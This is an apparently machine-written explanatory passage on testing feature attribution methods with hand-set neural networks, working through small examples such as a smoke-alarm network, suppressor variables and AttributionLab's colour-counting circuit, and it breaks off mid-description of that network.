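# Testing Feature Attribution Methods on Neural Networks with Hand-Set Weights

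## Feature attribution and the missing ground truth

Feature attribution explains one output of a neural network by scoring how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, an atom in a molecule) contributed to it. People use the scores to check, for example, whether a medical classifier responds to diseased tissue or to a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image.

Attribution scores are hard to check. A neural network is a function made of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a result. In a trained network, an optimisation procedure finds the weights from data, so nobody knows in advance which features the output depends on. Some researchers therefore use hand-set networks, in which a person chooses every weight so that the network computes a known rule, and compare the scores with that rule.

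### One small network, several answers

Take an alarm with three inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on): a smoke detector in the kitchen, x₁, a smoke detector in the hall, x₂, and a doorbell, x₃. A very small network computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. The doorbell has a weight of zero. The output is 1 when at least one detector is on and 0 when both are off.

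Suppose all three inputs are on and the alarm sounds. An attribution method gives each input a number. Together, these numbers form an attribution map, which people usually draw as a heatmap when the input is an image. The doorbell should get zero, but the right number for the kitchen detector is less clear, because the alarm would have sounded without it.

Many methods compare the real input with a baseline, an input that stands for "feature absent". For the alarm, the natural baseline b has all three inputs off. A photograph has no such obvious baseline, though a black image is a common choice. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) sort the common methods by how they work, and the alarm shows how much the methods' attributions can differ.

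Saliency scores a feature by the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with small changes in that feature. With both detectors on, the input to the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat, so all three features score zero. This is an example of saturation, where a unit's output hardly responds to changes in its input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it also gives three zeros.

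Integrated gradients (IG) collects gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

On this path, the alarm's output rises until α = ½ and then stays level. The gradient for each detector is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each detector scores ½ and the doorbell scores 0. The scores add up to f(x) − f(b) = 1, a property called completeness.

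Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how much the output drops. Switching off the kitchen detector leaves the hall detector on and the alarm sounding, so the kitchen detector scores 0, as do the other two inputs. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, switches the features on one at a time and averages the change each makes over every possible order. Whichever detector comes on first raises the output by 1 and the other then adds nothing, which again gives ½, ½ and 0. With m features there are 2ᵐ combinations, so exact calculation is infeasible for images. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values by passing the difference between the real output and the baseline output backwards through the layers.

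Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output score. It divides each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs, on the principle that as much relevance leaves a unit as enters it. There are several rules for the division. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that LRP could outperform every other method they tried at locating the right part of an image, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters.

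LIME switches features on and off, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them, giving more weight to the samples most like the real input. For images, it first cuts the picture into patches and treats each patch as one feature. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues (2025) write the fitted model as g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ, where zⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is absent, and φⱼ is the feature's score. SHAP, the family of Shapley approximations that includes DeepSHAP, has the same additive form.

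Grad-CAM instead starts from the activation maps of the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that slides one small grid of weights across the whole image). It scales each map using its gradients, combines the maps, and stretches the result to the size of the image, which makes the heatmap blurry.

For the alarm, saliency, gradient × input and occlusion assign zero importance to every input, while IG and the Shapley value split the credit between the detectors. The calculations are all correct, but the methods measure different things under the same name, importance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that each method describes a mathematical property of the network, and that the step from that property to "importance" needs justifying.

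### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the network uses, and plausible if it looks sensible to people. It can be either one without the other. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays gathered at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. Cancer is far more common at the cancer centre, which prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images, so the network could do well by reading the timestamp. If it did, a heatmap highlighting the lung would be plausible but unfaithful, and a faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, which would look absurd.

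This matters because the method is meant to find artefacts like the timestamp. Anyone who already suspected the timestamp could test for it directly by comparing the network's output with and without it. Attribution is most useful for artefacts that nobody suspected, and for those there is no ground truth to check the attribution against.

### Checks on trained networks

Researchers first judged attribution maps by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that a series of gradient methods appeared without quantitative evaluation. The SmoothGrad paper, which proposes averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, openly acknowledges judging maps by eye because it had no ground truth (the scores, or the set of relevant features, that a correct attribution should give). SmoothGrad's maps do look cleaner, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it is not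 clear that a correct map should be smooth. Inspection also rewards plausibility, since a viewer who sees the dog highlighted will tend to conclude that the network recognised the dog. *Zorro* (2021), which introduces an explanation method for networks that process graphs, says that collecting the true explanation from a trained network would be like asking the network what it was thinking.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a stricter test. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, or trained it on randomly assigned labels, and checked whether the maps changed. By Chaszczewicz's account, only two of the methods they examined passed fully; the others produced similar-looking maps for a working network and a useless one. Failure counts against a method, but it does not prove that the method disregards the weights in general. According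 to later work cited by Chaszczewicz, for some combinations of method and task the architecture alone can produce pictures that look like explanations. Passing shows only that the scores respond to the weights in some way, not that they are right.

Removal tests take out the features with the highest scores and measure how the output changes, since removing an important feature should do more damage. They fail on networks like the alarm, where removing either detector alone changes nothing. Holes in a picture may also change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing pixels. One variant retrains the network on the damaged data to avoid this second problem, but the new network may reach the old accuracy using a different feature.

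Researchers have also used axioms to defend attribution methods. The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four reasonable-looking requirements, including completeness and the rule that a feature which never affects the output gets zero. Yet Chaszczewicz cites a theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that for any method with two of those properties, completeness and linearity, users cannot in general do better than random guessing at tasks such as spotting a spurious feature. Many authors do not check the quality of their explanations. Islam and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of the works that described a machine-learning application as explainable had not measured it.

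### Training on designed data

Designing the data is the closest a researcher can get to ground truth without setting the weights by hand. For example, the researcher draws images in which a square means class A and a circle means class B, trains a network until it makes no errors, and then expects the heatmap to cover the shape.

The weak point is the assumption that a network with perfect accuracy has learned the intended rule, when it might have learned to detect corners instead. If the network uses only corners, a method that highlights only corners is faithful but counts as wrong under the designed answer key. Many models in one class can be equally accurate while using different information. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and Zhang and colleagues restate it for networks.

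Zhang and colleagues ran a small experiment to show that this happens. They trained a network on two images, one per class. The class 0 image contained a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge; the class 1 image contained a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. By design, the centre and edge objects both counted as relevant. The trained network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image in two, one part with only the centre object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge images correctly but only one of the two centre images, which is no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that the network relied on the edge and ignored the centre.

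Two training images barely constrain what a network learns, so the result shows that the problem can occur but is little evidence of how often it occurs with larger datasets. The word "ignored" is also slightly too strong. An image with only a centre object is a new kind of input for this network, which could fail on such images and still use the centre object as extra evidence when an edge object is present. The experiment does show that the network succeeded with the edge objects alone but not with the centre objects alone, and that the accuracy figure did not reveal this.

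Zhou and colleagues describe a less artificial case. An earlier benchmark had placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and its designers held that a correct attribution should fall on the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, from the background alone, and from the two together, so the background rule that the benchmark treated as ground truth was one of several that fit the data.

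### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues did not give up on trained networks. Their remedy is to spoil every other route to the answer.

The procedure for two classes first reassigns the labels, so that each image keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. No classifier that relies only on the original content can then have an expected accuracy above p* = max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, the original content carries no information about the label. The procedure then alters the images according to their new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every image in the positive class. A network whose expected accuracy exceeds p* must therefore be using the alteration.

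A model could reach the same accuracy on a finite test set by luck, but with 200 test images and r = 0.5, the chance of getting 95% right without using the alteration is below one in 10⁴⁰.

If positive images carry a watermark at the top and negative images carry one at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because its top edge is empty. Attribution to that empty edge would be correct, so Zhou and colleagues use the union of all regions that any alteration could have changed as the target for attribution.

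They trained 100 networks of a standard image architecture, each on a pair of similar bird species with random labels and one of five alterations (blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark). About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and in those networks nearly all of the attribution ought to have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested, including the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

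The results were worse in a version of the experiment that used text. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Because the labels were random, the network could only reach its accuracy of over 97% by using the articles. Its attention weights set how much each word contributes, and people often read them as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

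Zhang and colleagues list this procedure among those that offer no assurance that the network uses the intended features, which seems too harsh. With random labels, a highly accurate network must use something inside the altered region, which an ordinary designed dataset can't guarantee. But this doesn't establish which pixels of the watermark the network uses, so a method that highlights two of its letters may be right or wrong. Nor does it strictly rule out influence from outside the region. Zhou and colleagues concede that other features could distract a network with 95% accuracy, and argue that the distraction accounts for at most the 5% of errors. That is true of the network's decisions, but attribution methods usually explain the numerical score behind a decision, and pixels outside the region could change that score without changing the classification.

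When r is above 0.5 the original content is useful again, and the target becomes a range. Treating the altered region M and the original content O as two players, and accuracy as their joint winnings, Zhou and colleagues compute the Shapley value of M as

v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(∅) + a(M ∪ O) − a(O)],

where a(·) is the accuracy available from a given set of features. For a perfect classifier a(M) and a(M ∪ O) are both 1, a(∅) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r, so the share due to M is at least 1.5 − r. At r = 0.8 any share from 0.7 upwards is acceptable. A range like that can catch a bad method, but it cannot rank two decent ones.

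### The same trouble with graphs

Graph networks take as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Their benchmarks rely heavily on planted motifs, small patterns of nodes and edges that determine the label, and a method passes if it finds the motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, criticised this practice. Chaszczewicz summarises the ways in which they found that it can mislead:

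- The network may output class 0 by default and look only for the motif of class 1. No faithful method will then find the class 0 motif, because the network never looks for it.
- Part of a motif may be enough for the right answer, so a faithful method has no reason to return the whole.
- A trivial procedure, such as picking the nearest neighbours of a node, may recover the motif, in which case a good score shows nothing about the network.
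- The network may have learned the task badly, or its architecture may force it to process nodes outside the motif, and the explanation method takes the blame.

Faber and colleagues still saw a use for ground truth, and they built three artificial benchmarks meant to avoid these traps. The benchmarks are called infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Chaszczewicz reports that two explanation methods designed for graphs did poorly on them, gradient-based methods gave mixed results, and no method did well on all three. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) discusses the same criticisms and adds that on some existing benchmarks even a random choice of nodes or edges recovers the planted answer.

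In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three kinds of graph network on four motif datasets, and the best network of each kind classified the training and test data perfectly. In one dataset, the classes differ in whether the graph contains a five-node ring or a five-node "house", a square with a triangular roof. The house has one more edge than the ring, so the average number of edges per node is exactly 2 in every ring graph and 2.08 in every house graph. A network can classify perfectly by that average without recognising either shape. Three of the four datasets have a shortcut of this kind.

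At least one of the networks appears to have learned to use the nodes that raise the average instead of the planted motifs. Fontanesi and colleagues measured how well IG's scores picked out the relevant nodes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a network with fixed random internal weights, IG scored 0.776 against the planted motifs and 1.0 against the nodes that raise the average. For a convolutional graph network, the scores were 1.0 and 0.412. IG may have been right about both networks, although the planted motifs alone would suggest that it worked less well on the first. This is uncertain because the researchers infer which rule each network learned from the attributions themselves, whose reliability is what they are testing. However, counting edges is enough to show that both rules fit the data.

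### Choosing the weights

Rao and colleagues partly removed the doubt. They took trained image networks, arranged four pictures in a grid, and cut the connections between each picture and the outputs that classify the other three. Any attribution to a disconnected picture must then be wrong, whatever the network learned in training. They also put two pictures of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything of the target class. In one example, Grad-CAM marked a butterfly that could not have affected the output. However, the weights that process the connected picture still come from training, so the correct scores within that picture remain unknown.

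The remaining step is to choose all the weights. Zhang and colleagues did so with a convolutional network that counts coloured pixels, and other researchers have built networks that process sequences and molecules. Because researchers set the weights themselves, they don't have to ask whether the network learned the intended rule. However, these networks differ somewhat from the ones people want explained, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not fully resemble a trained network.

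Knowing a network's rule is also not enough to determine the correct attribution scores. All the smoke alarm's weights are visible, and they show that the doorbell should score zero, but they do not determine whether the kitchen detector should score a half or zero when the hall detector is also on.

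## What known weights say about which inputs matter

Known weights may not determine which attribution score each input should get. Networks with one or two units show why, and they are small enough for a reader to check every number by hand.

### One input, two answers

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a network with a single input and a single ReLU:

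f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The network has one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Its output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so saliency gives x a score of 0, even though only x could have raised the output. Occlusion gives x a score of f(2) − f(0) = 1. IG also gives x a score of 1, because the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, and the average gradient of 0.5 times the path length of 2 is 1.

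Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG in the same paper, regard saliency's zero as a fault. If an input differs from its baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, they require a non-zero score for that feature. This is a fair requirement for a score that people read as a contribution. But the gradient accurately describes the effect of small changes. If x moves from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1, the output stays at 1, and an engineer checking whether a slightly miscalibrated sensor could disturb the reading needs to know that. The difference from the baseline and the lack of local sensitivity both follow from the formula, but the formula doesn't define importance, so it doesn't determine which of the two a score should measure.

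### Either detector, or both

If a network has only one input, a method that attributes the whole change in output must assign all of it to that input. With two inputs, the method has to divide the change. Without its doorbell, the smoke alarm computes a logical OR of its two detectors. When both detectors were on, saliency and occlusion scored each one 0, while IG and the Shapley value scored each one ½.

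Suppose the owner, tired of false alarms from burnt toast, has the alarm rewired to sound only when both detectors are on. The network now computes a logical AND:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At (1, 1) the output is again 1. Switching off either detector silences the alarm, so occlusion gives 1 and 1. Along the IG path, both inputs equal α and the output is ReLU(2α − 1), which is 0 until α = ½. The gradient for each input is 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second, so IG gives ½ and ½. For the Shapley value, whichever detector comes on first adds 0 and the other then adds 1, so each detector's average over the two orders is ½.

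IG and the Shapley value thus give identical scores to two alarms that behave in opposite ways when a detector fails. Occlusion distinguishes them, giving scores of 0 and 0 for one alarm and 1 and 1 for the other, but these scores sum to 0 and 2 rather than to the output, which is 1 for both alarms.

Occlusion can also be run in reverse, starting from the baseline and switching on one detector alone. Each detector then scores 1 for OR and 0 for AND. Occlusion measures whether a feature is necessary, given the rest of the input, and the reversed test measures whether it is sufficient by itself. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the two results, (0 + 1)/2 for OR and (1 + 0)/2 for AND, so each detector gets 1/2 in both alarms and the value doesn't distinguish them.

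IG and the Shapley value had to agree on both alarms. Both methods give equal scores to features with equal roles and equal values, and the scores must add up to the change in output, so each feature gets ½. The methods can disagree when the values differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, which a network can compute as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Let the input be (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so IG gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives each ½, because raising either input alone from the baseline leaves the minimum at 0. Although Sundararajan and colleagues proposed IG, they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

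With a baseline of zeros, the scores for all four networks are as follows.

| Method | What it measures | One input, x = 2 | OR at (1, 1) | AND at (1, 1) | Minimum at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Effect of a tiny change in the feature | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Occlusion | Fall in output when this feature alone returns to the baseline | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Reversed occlusion | Rise in output when this feature alone leaves the baseline | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
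| IG | The feature's share of the rise as all features grow together | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| Shapley value | Average rise when the feature comes on, over all orders | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

The axioms rule out some attribution methods but leave more than one. Sundararajan and colleagues classify IG as a path method, meaning that it adds up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input. A route that switches on the kitchen detector first and the hall detector second would give the OR alarm scores of 1 and 0. These scores sum to the correct total, but they give one detector all the credit even though both have the same role in the network. Among methods that use a single path, only IG, which follows a straight line, always treats symmetric features alike. Methods that average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also do this.

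The baseline matters as much as the method, and changing it can change the scores even when the weights stay the same. If the hall detector has jammed and is always on, the sensible baseline for (1, 1) is (0, 1), with only the kitchen detector off. Under OR, the alarm sounds in both cases, and IG gives both detectors zero. Under AND, the kitchen detector now accounts for the whole change in output and scores 1, while the hall detector, which hasn't changed, scores 0.

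### An input that carries only noise

Most of these disagreements disappear when the network is linear, that is, when it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Each feature's effect is then the same whatever the values of the other features. Occlusion, IG and the Shapley value all give feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is its weight and bᵢ its baseline value, and gradient × input gives the same score when the baseline is zero. But linear networks raise a different dispute, even when their weights are known.

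Two microphones stand in a room with a humming machine. The first picks up a signal z together with the hum η, and the second picks up the hum alone:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η.

To keep the arithmetic short, let z and η each be +1 or −1, set by separate coin tosses. The task is to recover z, and the network f(x) = x₁ − x₂ does so perfectly. It needs the second microphone to do this, even though that microphone records nothing about the signal. Statisticians use the term suppressor variable for an input that has no relation to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

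When z = 1 and η = −1, the first microphone reads 0 and the second reads −1, so the output is 0 − (−1) = 1, which is correct. With a baseline of zero, which is also each microphone's average reading, all four methods give the first microphone a score of 0 and the second a score of 1, assigning all the credit for detecting the signal to the microphone that did not record it.

The example goes back to Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues' *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Their advice depends on the goal. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, whereas a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate must read the patient's mental state accurately, and a channel of pure noise can help with that.

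Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do with a more general version, in which the noise in the two inputs is Gaussian and only partly correlated. If c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂.

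With c = 0.8 and three times as much noise in the first input as in the second, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as that of the only informative input. Keeping just the top-scoring features would therefore not remove it. The gradient, LIME, IG and the usual form of SHAP all credit the suppressor. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for IG contains squared inputs, which cannot be right for a linear function, but the correct formula also credits the suppressor except when it happens to equal its baseline value.)

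Several methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the network's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the data. For the microphones, the covariances are 1 and 0, the reverse of the scores above. Pattern gets this result because it uses the data as well as the network.

### True to the model or true to the data

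*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave this dispute its usual name. The two sides disagree about whether scores should describe the network or the relations among the inputs and the target in the world.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the data should determine which inputs count as important. People use attribution scores to check a model against expert knowledge, discover which genes relate to a disease, or decide what to change in a patient's treatment. They argue that all of these uses assume that a high-scoring feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this requirement the statistical association property, and the common attribution methods do not satisfy it.

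In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may correct for age. A doctor who sees a high score for age could then wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. In hiring, a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may mean that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input. A regulator would want to treat these cases very differently but could not tell them apart from the weight alone. If the two microphones had recorded two independent pieces of evidence, the same weights of 1 and −1 would combine information instead of cancelling noise.

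Haufe and colleagues even question whether a network like this one "uses" its second input at all. Its output is statistically independent of the hum across the data. Changing the hum from −1 to +1 while holding z at 1 changes the readings from (0, −1) to (2, 1), but the output remains 1.

The opposing argument is that changing the second reading alone can change the network's output. Changing (0, −1) to (0, 1) turns the output from 1 to −1, which is the wrong answer. If the second microphone loses power and reads 0, the output is just x₁, which is 0 in half of all cases and then gives no verdict. A technician who unplugged the microphone because its covariance score was zero would break the system. On this view, an attribution method that assigns no importance to the second input misses the fact that the output depends on it.

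An attribution method that is true to the data can also credit an input that isn't connected to the network. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of the Shapley value that fill in missing features differently. The interventional version draws the missing values independently of the known ones, while the observational version draws values that are likely given the known ones. Suppose a network computes f(x) = x₁, and a second sensor, not connected to it, always shows the same reading as the first. The readings are +1 and −1 equally often, and both are now +1. The interventional scores are 1 and 0. In the observational version, either reading is enough to determine the output, so whichever is added first gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives scores of ½ and ½. These match the scores for the OR alarm, so the observational scores can't be used to tell whether the second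 sensor is connected.

The same thing happened when Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but the observational scores still gave it a share of the importance because it correlates with the inputs the model does have. That share is false as a description of the model's own inputs, but it could be useful to somebody checking for discrimination, since a model without access to a protected attribute may reconstruct it from other features.

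Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, and they support each option with an experiment. In the one supporting interventional scores, they trained a classifier on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them, in ranked order, to their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because the interventional score in a linear model is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average, and this is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average. Still, the experiment shows that an applicant who wants a particular bank to change its decision needs interventional scores.

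The experiment supporting observational scores is less circular. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then trained a sparse model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test would therefore prefer observational scores. However, interventional scores did about as well when Chen and colleagues trained a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and this took seconds instead of hours.

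Researchers who want attributions to be true to the data also disagree on a standard. Chen and colleagues choose observational Shapley values for this purpose, but these values do not satisfy the association property of Haufe and colleagues. In the example with readings of 0 and −1, z can be determined only from both readings together. The observational scores are therefore ½ and ½, as for the AND alarm, and the suppressor still gets credit. Three reasonable methods have now given the same two microphones scores of 0 and 1, ½ and ½, and 1 and 0.

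Association with the target, taken one feature at a time, has its own counterexample. The network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is on. If each input is a fair coin toss and the target is this same function, knowing one input leaves the target at fifty-fifty. Neither input has any association with the target, so the association property forbids crediting either of them, although together they determine it completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that single-feature association is not enough. Their own illustration, the product of two coin tosses, does not actually show it, because seeing a 1 on one coin raises the chance that the product is 1 from a quarter to a half. The "exactly one" function does.

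Martin and Haufe propose to bring in causal knowledge. In their example a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. By this formula, a reading of 125 after 20 units of carbohydrate implies about a 96% chance of diabetes, but after 100 units the chance is below 0.01%, since the breakfast accounts for the reading. Ordinary Shapley values accordingly give a large breakfast a negative score, as though it protected against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's modified version treats the other features as if somebody had set them from outside instead of merely observing them, and the breakfast's score becomes zero. To compute it, one has to know that both breakfast and diabetes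 affect glucose, which no inspection of a network's weights could reveal.

The weights of a hand-set network determine its output for any input, but they don't show which inputs tend to occur together or what causes them. A ground truth derived from the weights alone can therefore only be true to the model. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *WOMBAT* that their hand-set graph networks follow this view. The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) instead defines importance as statistical dependence on the target. Many popular methods did poorly on it when suppressors were present, but so would a faithful account of f(x) = x₁ − x₂ in which x₂ is a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues' warning still applies to anyone who treats a faithful score as a fact about the world.

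### What the weights do settle

The weights show which inputs can never affect the output, and a score that is true to the model must be zero for those inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues include this rule among their axioms, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls it Dummy. Observational Shapley values can break the rule by giving such inputs nonzero scores, which Chen and colleagues defend only when the aim is to learn about the data.

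Whoever writes the answer key has to examine the whole function over a stated range of inputs to decide whether an input matters. A zero gradient at one point does not prove that an input is irrelevant. In the OR alarm, the gradient for each detector is zero at (1, 1), but the detectors matter at other inputs. A non-zero weight does not prove that an input matters either, since two routes through a network may cancel, as in ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₃). The range has to be stated because a term such as ReLU(x₃ − 1) has no effect when x₃ is 0 or 1, but does have one if a method sets x₃ to 2.

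The weights also determine the effect of any fully described intervention. Switching off the kitchen detector while the hall detector stays on lowers the AND alarm's output by 1, regardless of the attribution method. The description has to be complete because interventions that sound similar can have different effects, as "change the hum" and "change the second reading" do for the two microphones.

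Two features should receive equal scores if they play identical roles, have equal values in the input, and have equal values in the baseline. For the OR alarm, this rules out 1 and 0 but permits 0 and 0, ½ and ½, or 1 and 1. Requiring the scores to sum to the change in output leaves only ½ and ½, but that requirement is a separate choice about what the scores are for, and occlusion was not designed to meet it.

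These facts support several kinds of ground truth, of which the least strict is a set of relevant features. For both alarms, the set contains the two detectors and excludes the doorbell. Scores of ½ and ½ therefore pass a test based on this set as readily as 1 and 1, so the test cannot show whether a method distinguishes OR from AND. The test is also not quite neutral, because occlusion fails it on the OR alarm for correctly showing that neither detector was necessary. Matuszek and colleagues use such a set, marking every atom in any copy of the motif as relevant. A molecule with two separate copies is like the OR alarm, since removing an atom from one copy leaves the other for the network to detect.

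If a ground truth includes signs to show whether each feature raises or lowers the output, it needs a definition of "raises". In the example with readings of 0 and −1, the second microphone has a weight of −1, so a small increase in its reading lowers the output. But its actual reading is below the baseline, which raises the output by 1. Saliency gives the microphone a negative score and IG gives it a positive one, and both are correct because saliency measures the first effect and IG measures the second.

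Claims about the magnitude of scores need the most justification. They are easiest to defend when the network adds up separate contributions, because occlusion, IG and the Shapley value then give the same scores. Several of the large hand-set networks count things, which makes such claims easier to justify. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs so that adding or removing any relevant pixel changes the output by the same amount. This justifies equal scores and rules out redundancy in which removing one input has no effect. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, likewise expects a's and b's to receive scores of roughly equal size and opposite sign in a network that compares how many of each a string contains. For a network that looks for certain letter patterns, where several letters have to occur together, Hao requires only that a letter's score be non-zero exactly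 when the letter belongs to such a pattern.

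## A convolutional network that counts coloured pixels

The main network in *AttributionLab* finds the most common colour in a picture. Zhang and colleagues presented the paper in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and revised it in 2024. Each picture is 224 by 224 pixels, with a dark grey background whose red, green and blue values are (20, 20, 20). Four shapes lie on the background, each a triangle, square or circle of random size in its own colour. Every pixel inside a shape has an even chance of taking the shape's colour or staying grey, so the shapes look speckled. The correct class is the colour with the most pixels.

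### Recognising orange

Colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the network needs a circuit that responds to one whole number and to no other. Zhang and colleagues begin with a circuit that detects whether x is greater than i:

I₍>ᵢ₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

If x is a whole number above i, the two inner terms differ by exactly 1, so the output is 1. Otherwise both terms are zero. Subtracting two of these circuits gives one that recognises the number N:

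I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x)).

With N = 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1, so only 5 produces an output of 1.

A colour detector combines three such circuits, one each for red, green and blue:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2).

When the detector for an orange with values (255, 127, 0) receives a pixel of that colour, all three circuits output 1 and C = ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. A pixel of (255, 128, 0) looks the same by eye but fails the green check, so C = ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. A background pixel fails all three checks, so C = ReLU(0 − 2) = 0.

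The circuit is exact for whole numbers, but methods such as IG also feed it the fractions in between. Over these, I_N rises steadily from 0 at N − 1 to 1 at N, then falls back to 0 at N + 1. Each of an orange pixel's three colour values therefore sits at a peak, where the slope changes abruptly and the gradient is undefined. Software usually takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, which makes the circuit's gradient 1 for each colour value. This implies that slightly more green would strengthen the response, when in fact any change weakens it. The problem follows from Zhang and colleagues' formulas, though they do not discuss it. It is an awkward feature for a test of gradient methods, since a trained network has no particular reason to place all its important inputs at points where the gradient is undefined.

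The network applies the detectors to every pixel through a convolutional layer whose grid is one pixel wide and one pixel high. The result is four maps of zeros and ones, one for each colour. (Some extra channels respond to colours outside the design and disturb the counts, in imitation of a trained network's erratic output on unfamiliar inputs.)

### From detection to a class

The next layers add up the values in each map. In the simpler version, every weight is 1 and the grid moves by its own width, so no pixel counts twice. For example, a 3 × 3 grid reduces a 6 × 6 map to 2 × 2, and a 2 × 2 grid then reduces that to a single number, the total.

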